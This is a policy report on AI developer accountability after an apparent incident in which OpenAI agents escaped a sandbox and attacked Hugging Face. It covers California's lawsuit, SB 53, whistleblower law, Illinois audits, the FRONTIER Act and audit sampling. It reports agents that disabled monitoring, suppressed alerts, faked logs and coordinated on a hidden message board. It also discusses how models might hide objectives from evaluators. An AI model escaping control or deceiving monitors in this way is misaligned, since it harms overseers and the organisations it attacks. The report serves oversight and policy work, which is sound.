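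The report was much weaker on the company's conduct because OpenAI had limited what the investigators could examine. They could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. An attorney general trying to prove that OpenAI misled the public would need to know what its managers knew and when, but the agreement did not cover that.

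A company can answer a subpoena honestly and still hand over false records if its models altered them without anyone noticing. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Investigators will therefore need to compare a developer's logs with records that its models could not reach, such as those held by a victim or an internet provider.

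### Whether OpenAI owed California a report

If the break-in was a critical safety incident, OpenAI's 15-day deadline expired on 5 August at the latest. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". No SB 53 report of the incident has become public. Reports are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing, though Snow's answer makes this unlikely. KQED noted that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

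Snow spoke before the independent report came out. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, partly because nobody outside the company knew if the agents had tried to hide their activity. The faked logs suggest that they had. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part of the definition to meet.

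They also object that the law works backwards, because reports are supposed to produce information about incidents, but a developer needs that information to tell whether it must report. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is reasonable, but it is harder to defend when the unreported incident is a developer's models escaping its control and attacking another company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

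### Letters and subpoenas

State attorneys general moved faster than the agencies that administer AI law. On 4 August, a group of them wrote to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) complained that the company had never confirmed that its isolated environment was really isolated. Fifteen states joined the group, which also called for protecting employees from retaliation for reporting problems, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

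Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which it announced on 24 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* (2026) notes that the state defined the incident by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on 19 August. Specifying the dates was sensible, because a company can edit a web page after investigators start asking about it.

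Alabama also demanded the names of OpenAI staff who had raised safety concerns. Investigators want to interview such people because they can say what managers knew. But an engineer who raised a concern privately may not want to be on a list that the employer compiles for a state prosecutor, and the prospect of being named may discourage other engineers from raising concerns.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in early September. He served a subpoena in October and asked anyone with information about the incident to come forward. His office already had some leverage because Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates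 OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI said in October that it looked forward to working with Bonta's office. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents only in general terms. If so, the subpoenas produced very little that the state could not have found itself. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had even less success with their requests for records.

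### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which the state treats as evidence of poor monitoring.

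The state's two legal grounds are both much older than AI law:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to everyone with an internet-connected computer outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

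The complaint's caption cites only these two laws, not SB 53, although the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, which seems similar to breaking a safety framework. Under the ban on unlawful practices, the state could later cite a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim.

Bonta has practical reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law to SB 53. To prove a false statement under SB 53, he would have to overcome the good-faith exception. Under the older law, he needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed them. He also avoids arguing about whether the break-in met SB 53's definition of an incident, after another state office had already said it did not.

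The drawback is a much lower penalty per violation, $2,500 for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. More importantly, the state has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged danger and give up any profits from the misconduct.

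The nuisance claim is the riskier one. California courts have accepted public nuisance claims against companies that sold lead paint, but in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a similar claim against opioid makers. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed one company, which contained the intrusion. The state has to persuade a judge that the wider danger is already a nuisance.

#### The 80 incidents

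Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the more carefully worded complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts losses of control reported by OpenAI, not organisations attacked. Several incidents involved outsiders, including Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a software repository. In another, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

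IBTimes UK reported that only 27 of the incidents were public when the state sued, so OpenAI had told investigators about more than 50 that it had not announced. The inquiry therefore obtained one important fact, even though the state describes OpenAI as uncooperative. If OpenAI judged these incidents by the standard that Snow applied to the Hugging Face break-in, no California agency would have learned the number of incidents from SB 53's incident reports.

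The state also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until staff stepped in. If this is true, faster alerts alone will not fix the problem.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply from CNBC. OpenAI said that since the break-in it had made an "extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", and listed a technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. It said the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

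OpenAI has a point about being singled out. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised access by their models, and a developer that discloses more incidents gives prosecutors more to use against it. If OpenAI loses while companies that disclose less face no questions, others may decide to publish less. But the state's complaint is partly about what OpenAI did not publish, and a company can't claim much credit for openness about incidents it revealed only to investigators.

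Four non-profits had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of loss-of-control events, including a false tip that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs can't sue under SB 53. They can use the Unfair Competition Law to get around this, but they must show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for a campaign group that wasn't hacked.

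### Whom whistleblower laws protect

OpenAI's staff knew about the irregular activity in May, two months before Hugging Face's announcement. If an employee had gone to the attorney general then, the inquiry could have started before the attack. Several laws protect whistleblowers from retaliation, but differ on who qualifies, where they can report a concern and what the concern must be about.

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | What about |
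|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| California, general labour law | Any employee | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A breach of any law or regulation |
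| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A manager or a public body | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders | The company's own channel, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

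The SB 53 protection is narrow. A security engineer who monitors test environments would probably qualify. A salesperson who hears that colleagues skipped a safety test might not, and would have to rely on the general law, which requires a suspected breach of some law. Contractors don't qualify under SB 53, although developers use many of them to test models. An employee worried about a danger below the catastrophic threshold, such as a model that repeatedly hacks small websites, has no SB 53 protection unless the company has also broken the act.

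SB 53 goes further than the general law in some ways. It protects reports of a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief their directors every quarter. They may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making protected reports. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from exit agreements that had threatened them with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company.

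Employee reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the statute's text on CounselStack, a legal database. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals, which should show whether insiders use the reporting channel. New York has no whistleblower rules specific to AI developers, so staff there rely on general law.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

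On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The AP also reported the researchers' side in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

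The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who shares details of unreleased models, particularly models that can hack. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule to give METR information it needed.

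SB 53 may not help the researchers, whichever account is accurate. Their jobs probably made them covered employees, but METR, a private organisation, is not on the act's list of people whom employees may safely tell. SB 53 would have protected the same message to the attorney general if it concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If the researchers had also raised the concerns with their managers, they could claim that OpenAI fired them for that. They would have to show that those reports contributed to the decision, and OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway.

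This gap matters because governments rely on evaluators such as METR for skills that their own offices lack. An evaluator usually sees what management agrees to show it, as in the Hugging Face investigation. Staff who talk to it freely can point out what is missing. Legislators could expand the list of protected recipients to include evaluators that a developer already works with. The developer would already have confidentiality agreements with them, so the change would put few additional secrets at risk.

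## Independent audits

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year and hand over all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under such a law for advanced AI. The methods will probably come from accounting, where outsiders have checked companies' statements about themselves for more than a century.

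### How an audit works

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to require a named executive to approve the safeguards on any model that reaches a danger threshold.

The auditor and the developer first agree on which months, models and promises the audit covers. The auditor then turns each promise into statements that can be checked against records. For example, a promise to test every new model before release becomes a list of models with a release date for each. Vague promises, which are common in existing frameworks, are harder to check. If the framework only commits the company to run tests "where appropriate", the auditor can check little more than whether the company considered running them.

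The auditor needs access to the test logs, the minutes of release meetings and the full text of any document the company published with redactions. An auditor who accepts a folder from the legal department sees only what the lawyers selected, so a careful auditor asks to search the company's record systems.

The auditor compares the records with the company's statements in both directions. Looking for a log of each test in the transparency report will expose tests that never happened, and looking for each logged result in the report will expose bad results that the company left out. Auditors also test controls, the routines that should make a company keep its promises even when someone forgets. To test the executive's approval, the auditor could ask an engineer to try to release a dummy model without it. If the release software allows this, the company has been relying on staff to remember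 to get approval.

Auditors can use interviews to understand what the records show. The engineer who ran the biological tests may say that half of them crashed and that a colleague marked them as complete. Auditors should hold these interviews without a manager in the room. Staff also need to believe that they won't be fired for speaking candidly, which may be harder at OpenAI since the October dismissals.

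Finally, the auditor drafts a report, lets the company correct factual errors and states a conclusion. Some months later, the auditor should return to check whether the company has fixed the problems. This visit is easy to skip, but without it a company can ignore the findings with little consequence.

### Procedure and substance

In a procedural audit, the auditor checks that a company took the required steps, such as running every biological test on time and having an executive sign the form. In a substantive audit, the auditor checks whether the tests could have detected a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards reduced the risk. A company that installed a filter for dangerous questions on the promised date could pass a procedural audit even if anyone could get past the filter by splitting a question into five harmless-looking parts.

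Procedural and substantive reviews need different people. Someone trained in accounting can match dates and signatures, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. Judging whether the filter works takes biologists and machine-learning researchers, who may reasonably disagree. A procedural review is therefore easier to write into law, and its conclusions are easier to defend in court. Procedural review is still useful because a company that skips its own tests has no basis for claiming that its safeguards work.

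*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside party assess whether a company is following its framework. It covers six questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings affect its decisions, and when the review takes place. For each question, Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" option, so a company can start small. They expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, but also to bring some security risk and expense, and possibly embarrassment. Illinois's legislators had to settle most of the same questions.

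### Illinois's audit duty

#### What the audit covers

The audit tests compliance only with Section 10 of the act, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole act. Section 10 contains the duties to publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports and send the state quarterly summaries of internal use. It also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on incident reporting, registration and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them.

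An auditor can still examine how a developer handled an incident, because the developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to incidents, and must then follow that framework. But the auditor has no clear duty to check whether the developer told the state within 72 hours. This omission is odd because California's officials and OpenAI's critics have spent months arguing about an incident that apparently went unreported.

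Cooley also tells clients that AI audits involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". Illinois's law doesn't require that, but it does require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. This goes somewhat beyond matching dates, since an auditor could criticise a safety executive whom the sales team routinely overrules. The auditor doesn't have to say whether the model is safe.

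#### Who may audit

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The state does not license auditors or approve the choice. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* reports that a legislator named Didech was comfortable with the requirement because both "small boutique firms" and the big international accounting firms could do the work.

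Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer security advice would be disqualified. It also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, or stop an auditor from taking a job at the company right after the report is issued. Cooley compares the Illinois audit with the yearly audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, which is stricter, an auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

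In experiments in other industries, auditors reported more accurately when the company under audit didn't choose and pay them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's legislators are considering mandatory audits and looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select their own auditors.

#### By what standard

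Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a specific body of rules, but AI safety has no equivalent. Critics quoted in *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies* objected that reviewers might have to make subjective judgements. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a similar point at the panel that Keith covered, and suggested having established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization set objective criteria.

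The criticism that auditors lack a national standard for AI safety is fair, but it applies more to audits of substance. An auditor can establish whether a test took place without such a standard. However, the auditor's main task is to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", and auditors may interpret that phrase differently. If a company ran 38 of its 40 promised tests, one auditor may call that substantial compliance, while another may ask which two tests it skipped.

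#### Access and the report

Developers must give auditors unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. They may also impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on the premises and banning copies or notes. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a leaked evaluation of biological weapons could help somebody build one. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of log entries, and will leave few working papers for anyone checking the audit later. The access clause refers only to "materials", so a reluctant developer could argue that it excludes interviews with staff and tests of live systems.

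The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the assessment of internal controls
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

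The signature is an important addition, because an outsider will personally vouch for something that the company's own managers don't have to certify.

Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public and to send the redacted version to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as for its other documents. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act entitles them only to the redacted text. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so it seems to have expected officials to obtain them sometimes, presumably by subpoena.

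Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the act sets no date for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor working early that year would have almost no records to examine. A developer could reasonably hire an auditor that autumn and publish the first report in 2029.

#### What happens after a bad report

A developer that doesn't hire an auditor faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Breaking the framework carries the same maximum penalties. A critical report isn't a violation in itself, but the attorney general could use the auditor's list of deviations as evidence that the developer broke the framework. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may turn into "roadmaps for regulators".

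A developer therefore has a financial reason to prefer an auditor who finds most deviations immaterial. After a critical report, it has no duty to follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. Online platforms in the EU must do one or the other within a month of receiving their auditors' recommendations. Illinois could add the same rule with little extra burden, which would give the next year's auditor a list of promises to check.

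### The federal alternatives

The third layer of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an outside auditor, but the accord names no standard for the audit, does not settle who chooses the auditor and sets no penalty. A developer could apparently satisfy this layer with either a short review by a friendly consultant or a six-month investigation, and in both cases could truthfully say that an outsider had audited it.

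The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is much more specific and provides for two reviews. One is a yearly compliance audit of large developers, worded much like Illinois's. It would test only whether the company followed its framework, but it would give auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents.

In the other review, an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would each have to hire one.

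#### The verifier's test

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The verifier therefore has to answer a substantive and extremely hard question about safety, such as whether benefits of $5 billion a year outweigh the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

- If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the model passes easily.
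- If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model fails.

Verifiers cannot choose confidently between those two probabilities with the evidence available today. They would probably judge instead whether the developer's safeguards match the best that others have achieved, which is easier to defend but does not establish which probability is correct.

#### How the verifier would work

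An organisation applying for a licence as a verifier must submit a plan of its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once hired, it reports at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer can't delay or soften what officials see. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. By day 30, the developer must send the findings and the verifier's opinion to the department.

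If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development or internal use. Officials can also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. Illinois's law contains none of these provisions.

Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, likes the bill because competing organisations can improve their methods and the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails. But catastrophes are likely to be rare, so a lenient verifier could approve careless developers for years before any model failed badly enough to expose it. Meanwhile, developers could choose it over stricter competitors. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury. This may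 attract firms that would otherwise find the work too risky, but it means a negligent verifier could lose little besides its licence. The officials who renew and revoke licences would therefore need to check some of the verifiers' work themselves.

| Review | Question or standard | Who chooses the reviewer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Did the developer substantially comply with Section 10, including its own framework? | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
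| White House accord | None named | Not settled | None named |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Did the developer substantially comply with its framework? | Developer | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Do the safeguards make the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? | Developer, from licensed organisations | $1 million per violation per day |

#### The bill's prospects

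LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and shows the bill waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Trahan has since started to rewrite it. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would leave stronger state laws in place, and that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) says the revisions would also expand independent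 verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Two of the three speakers at Keith's panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If it eventually does, Illinois's act offers a way to avoid double audits. The state can designate a federal law with equivalent audit and incident rules, and a developer can then declare that it will comply with the Illinois act by following the federal law. Breaking the federal rules would then also violate the Illinois act.

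### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey this. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's own statements.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best outside reviews of AI that existed when the proposal appeared in January. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. For the developer with the biological tests, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat some of those tests on the model and find that the published scores are accurate. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the company had run other tests and hidden the results.

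At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. The auditor might read the full test logs and release minutes and discover an untested version of the model that staff use internally. The auditor still could not rule out deliberate deception, since managers willing to forge logs could probably fool an auditor who had only those logs.

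AAL-3 and AAL-4 are goals, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet. The auditor would make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to change the audit's conclusion. To do so, the auditor would have to detect forgeries by the company's managers and by its models, like the faked activity logs at OpenAI.

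"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It also recommends that auditors attach conditions to each conclusion, so that the conclusion expires when, for example, the company changes the model. This is a good idea, and Illinois's yearly audit cycle doesn't include it. A developer that releases a new model every two months could publish an audit in March that covers none of the models on sale by December.

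The proposal also calls for an accreditation programme, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an official "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Some of its contributors work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may gain if lawmakers adopt it. Their potential gain is a reason to examine the cost of each level closely, but it doesn't weaken the case for stating the level on every report.

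### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely, by sending them questions, so they can't tell whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring software. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent assessors access like an employee's, usually at a desk in the developer's offices. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already host outside officials in a similar way.

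The assessors would examine three things to begin with:

- whether the monitoring of the company's own AI agents covers the activity that matters, and whether staff act on its warnings
- whether agents can get around the restrictions on them
- whether models behave deceptively or cheat on tasks at any stage, from training to everyday use

Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request for information. It could redact sensitive details, but the assessors would control the rest of the text and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board and, once the practice had matured, to a government body if the board failed to act.

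Control over the text would be a change, because no framework that Stelling and colleagues scored promised it. Working on site may also reassure developers, who would be more comfortable letting an assessor read a secret document in a locked room than emailing it. But assessors will come across secrets unrelated to their task, and staff will have to spend time helping them. Assessors who work alongside engineers for two years may also start to see problems as the engineers do. Rotating assessors would help, though each replacement would need months to learn the company's systems.

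Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators under an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The state safety laws would make these statements binding only if the companies wrote them into their published frameworks.

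### What outsiders have reviewed so far

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. This is encouraging evidence for the method, since one person with access found real flaws quickly, but the review left the other monitoring systems unexamined.

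METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI included six days on site. It was limited in period and subject, and the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than they could read. They would have had to review 200 agents a day to examine each of the roughly 1,200 on the hidden message board individually. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

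| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days |
| Purpose | Pilot of the method | Investigation of the break-in |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour during the incident |
| Main result | Several unknown vulnerabilities | An account of how the agents cooperated and hid their activity |
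| Outside the reviewers' reach | The other monitoring systems | The model itself, direct infrastructure data, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response |

Neither review was a compliance audit, because no one asked METR to establish whether Anthropic or OpenAI had kept the promises in its safety framework, as Illinois's auditors will have to do. METR's experience still suggests that those auditors will need a clear scope, good access and enough time. A reviewer with a narrow question and good access can find a lot in three weeks, but reviewers who have six days to answer a broad question from thousands of agent records have to rely on tools they don't trust.

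Other published outside work mainly tests particular models. Evaluators have tested models shortly before release, versions with the safeguards removed, and in some cases models that the company uses only internally. Companies report these tests in the transparency report's entry on outside evaluators, but that entry does not mean anyone has audited the company.

### What testing a model can't establish

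All these arrangements rely to some degree on testing how models behave. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators expect too much from such tests. Their central argument is that a model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it is evaluated would give the same answers as a model with no hidden objective, so an auditor could not tell them apart by their answers. Concealment is a practical concern because models can sometimes recognise tests.

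The paper describes five levels of access, which are questioning the model, reading documents, seeing part of the model's internal workings, seeing all of them, and having access on the scale of a state. The "audit gap" is the difference between the level that a law's accepted evidence implicitly assumes and the level that independent evaluators can get. The paper puts California's SB 53 in its worst category because, in the paper's reading, the law's claims about catastrophic risk assume access to a model's internals that no outsider routinely has. The paper bases its measure of evaluators' access on voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025 and excludes one-off arrangements, so it would not capture reviews like the one at Anthropic.

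They propose limiting the weight that laws give to behavioural tests and letting evaluators look inside models. One technique is a linear probe, a simple statistical detector that reads a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Even with those figures, most of a probe's flags would be wrong if deception were rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of the 100 will also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. Investigators would need another way to sort the flags. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that reading models' internals isn't mature enough to close the gap alone, and that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model shows a particular bias.

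#### The best reply

Defenders of current audits can first point out that SB 53 and Illinois's act require a developer to describe its tests, carry them out and report them honestly. An auditor can check all of that from records and interviews, however deceptive the model is. Neither law requires the developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives, which is the stricter standard assumed in the argument.

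Tests can also be useful without being conclusive. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. The auditor's estimate after a pass depends on how well a model with such an objective could hide it:

| Chance that a model with a hidden objective passes | Auditor's estimate after a pass |
|---|---|
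| 20% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%. The last row is the case Seth and Sankarapu describe, where the auditor learns nothing from the test. Nobody knows which row applies to today's models, and tests probably become less informative as models get better at recognising them. An auditor who reports a pass should therefore also report how hard the evaluators tried to catch a model hiding something.

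The reply is strongest on safeguards. A developer can claim that its model couldn't do much harm even if it tried, because monitors would catch it and the sandbox would hold. An auditor can test that claim by acting as a hostile model and trying to escape, much as METR did with Anthropic's monitors. The test doesn't measure the model's objectives and doesn't need to. But a failed attempt shows only that this auditor didn't get out. A more capable model may succeed, so the auditor would have to repeat the test with each new generation.

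## Spot checks and inspections

Auditors and inspectors seldom have time to examine everything a company declares. METR and Redwood Research could not read the records of all 1,200 agents at OpenAI, and Illinois's auditors will not have time to read every log behind a year of transparency reports. In a spot check, an inspector examines some of the items and draws conclusions about the rest. The inspector, not the company, has to choose the sample, because the company would pick favorable examples.

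### How many items to inspect

Suppose a developer declares N training runs and has described d of them falsely. An inspector picks n runs at random. The chance of picking at least one false run is:

1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no false runs.

If a developer declares 60 runs compliant and 2 of those declarations are false, an inspector who examines 6 runs at random has about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the falsely declared runs. The chance of missing both is (54 × 53) ÷ (60 × 59), or about 81%. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one, the inspector would have to examine 41 runs.

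| False runs among 60 | Chance that 6 inspections include one | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54 |
| 2 | 19% | 41 |
| 6 | 48% | 19 |

Sampling therefore works quite well against a company that lies often, but poorly against one that lies once. For the same proportion of lies, an inspector also needs to check a smaller share of the runs when there are more of them. If a developer had 600 runs and lied about 20, the same proportion as 2 in 60, an inspector would need only 65 inspections for a 90% chance of catching at least one lie.

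An inspector who draws a false run may not recognise it, because a log in which someone marked crashed tests as complete may look like any other log. If the inspector spots a false run only half the time, the 19% falls to about 10%.

Repeated inspections improve these odds. If the developer lies about 2 runs in 60 every year and an inspector with perfect judgement examines 6 each time, the chance of finding at least one false report in five years is about 65%. A tip helps even more. If an employee says that the problem is somewhere among 12 particular runs, and both false ones are there, examining 6 of the 12 gives a 77% chance of finding at least one. A sensible inspector would use some visits to follow tips and choose the rest at random, so that any run could be examined.

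The company also has to commit to its list before the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise it can correct the records of whichever runs the inspector asks for.

### Runs that are not on the list

The formula works only if every run is on the list. If the developer in the example leaves out its two embarrassing runs and describes the other 58 honestly, an inspector could examine all 58 and find nothing wrong. Sampling from the list can't reveal missing runs, so someone has to check separately that the list is complete.

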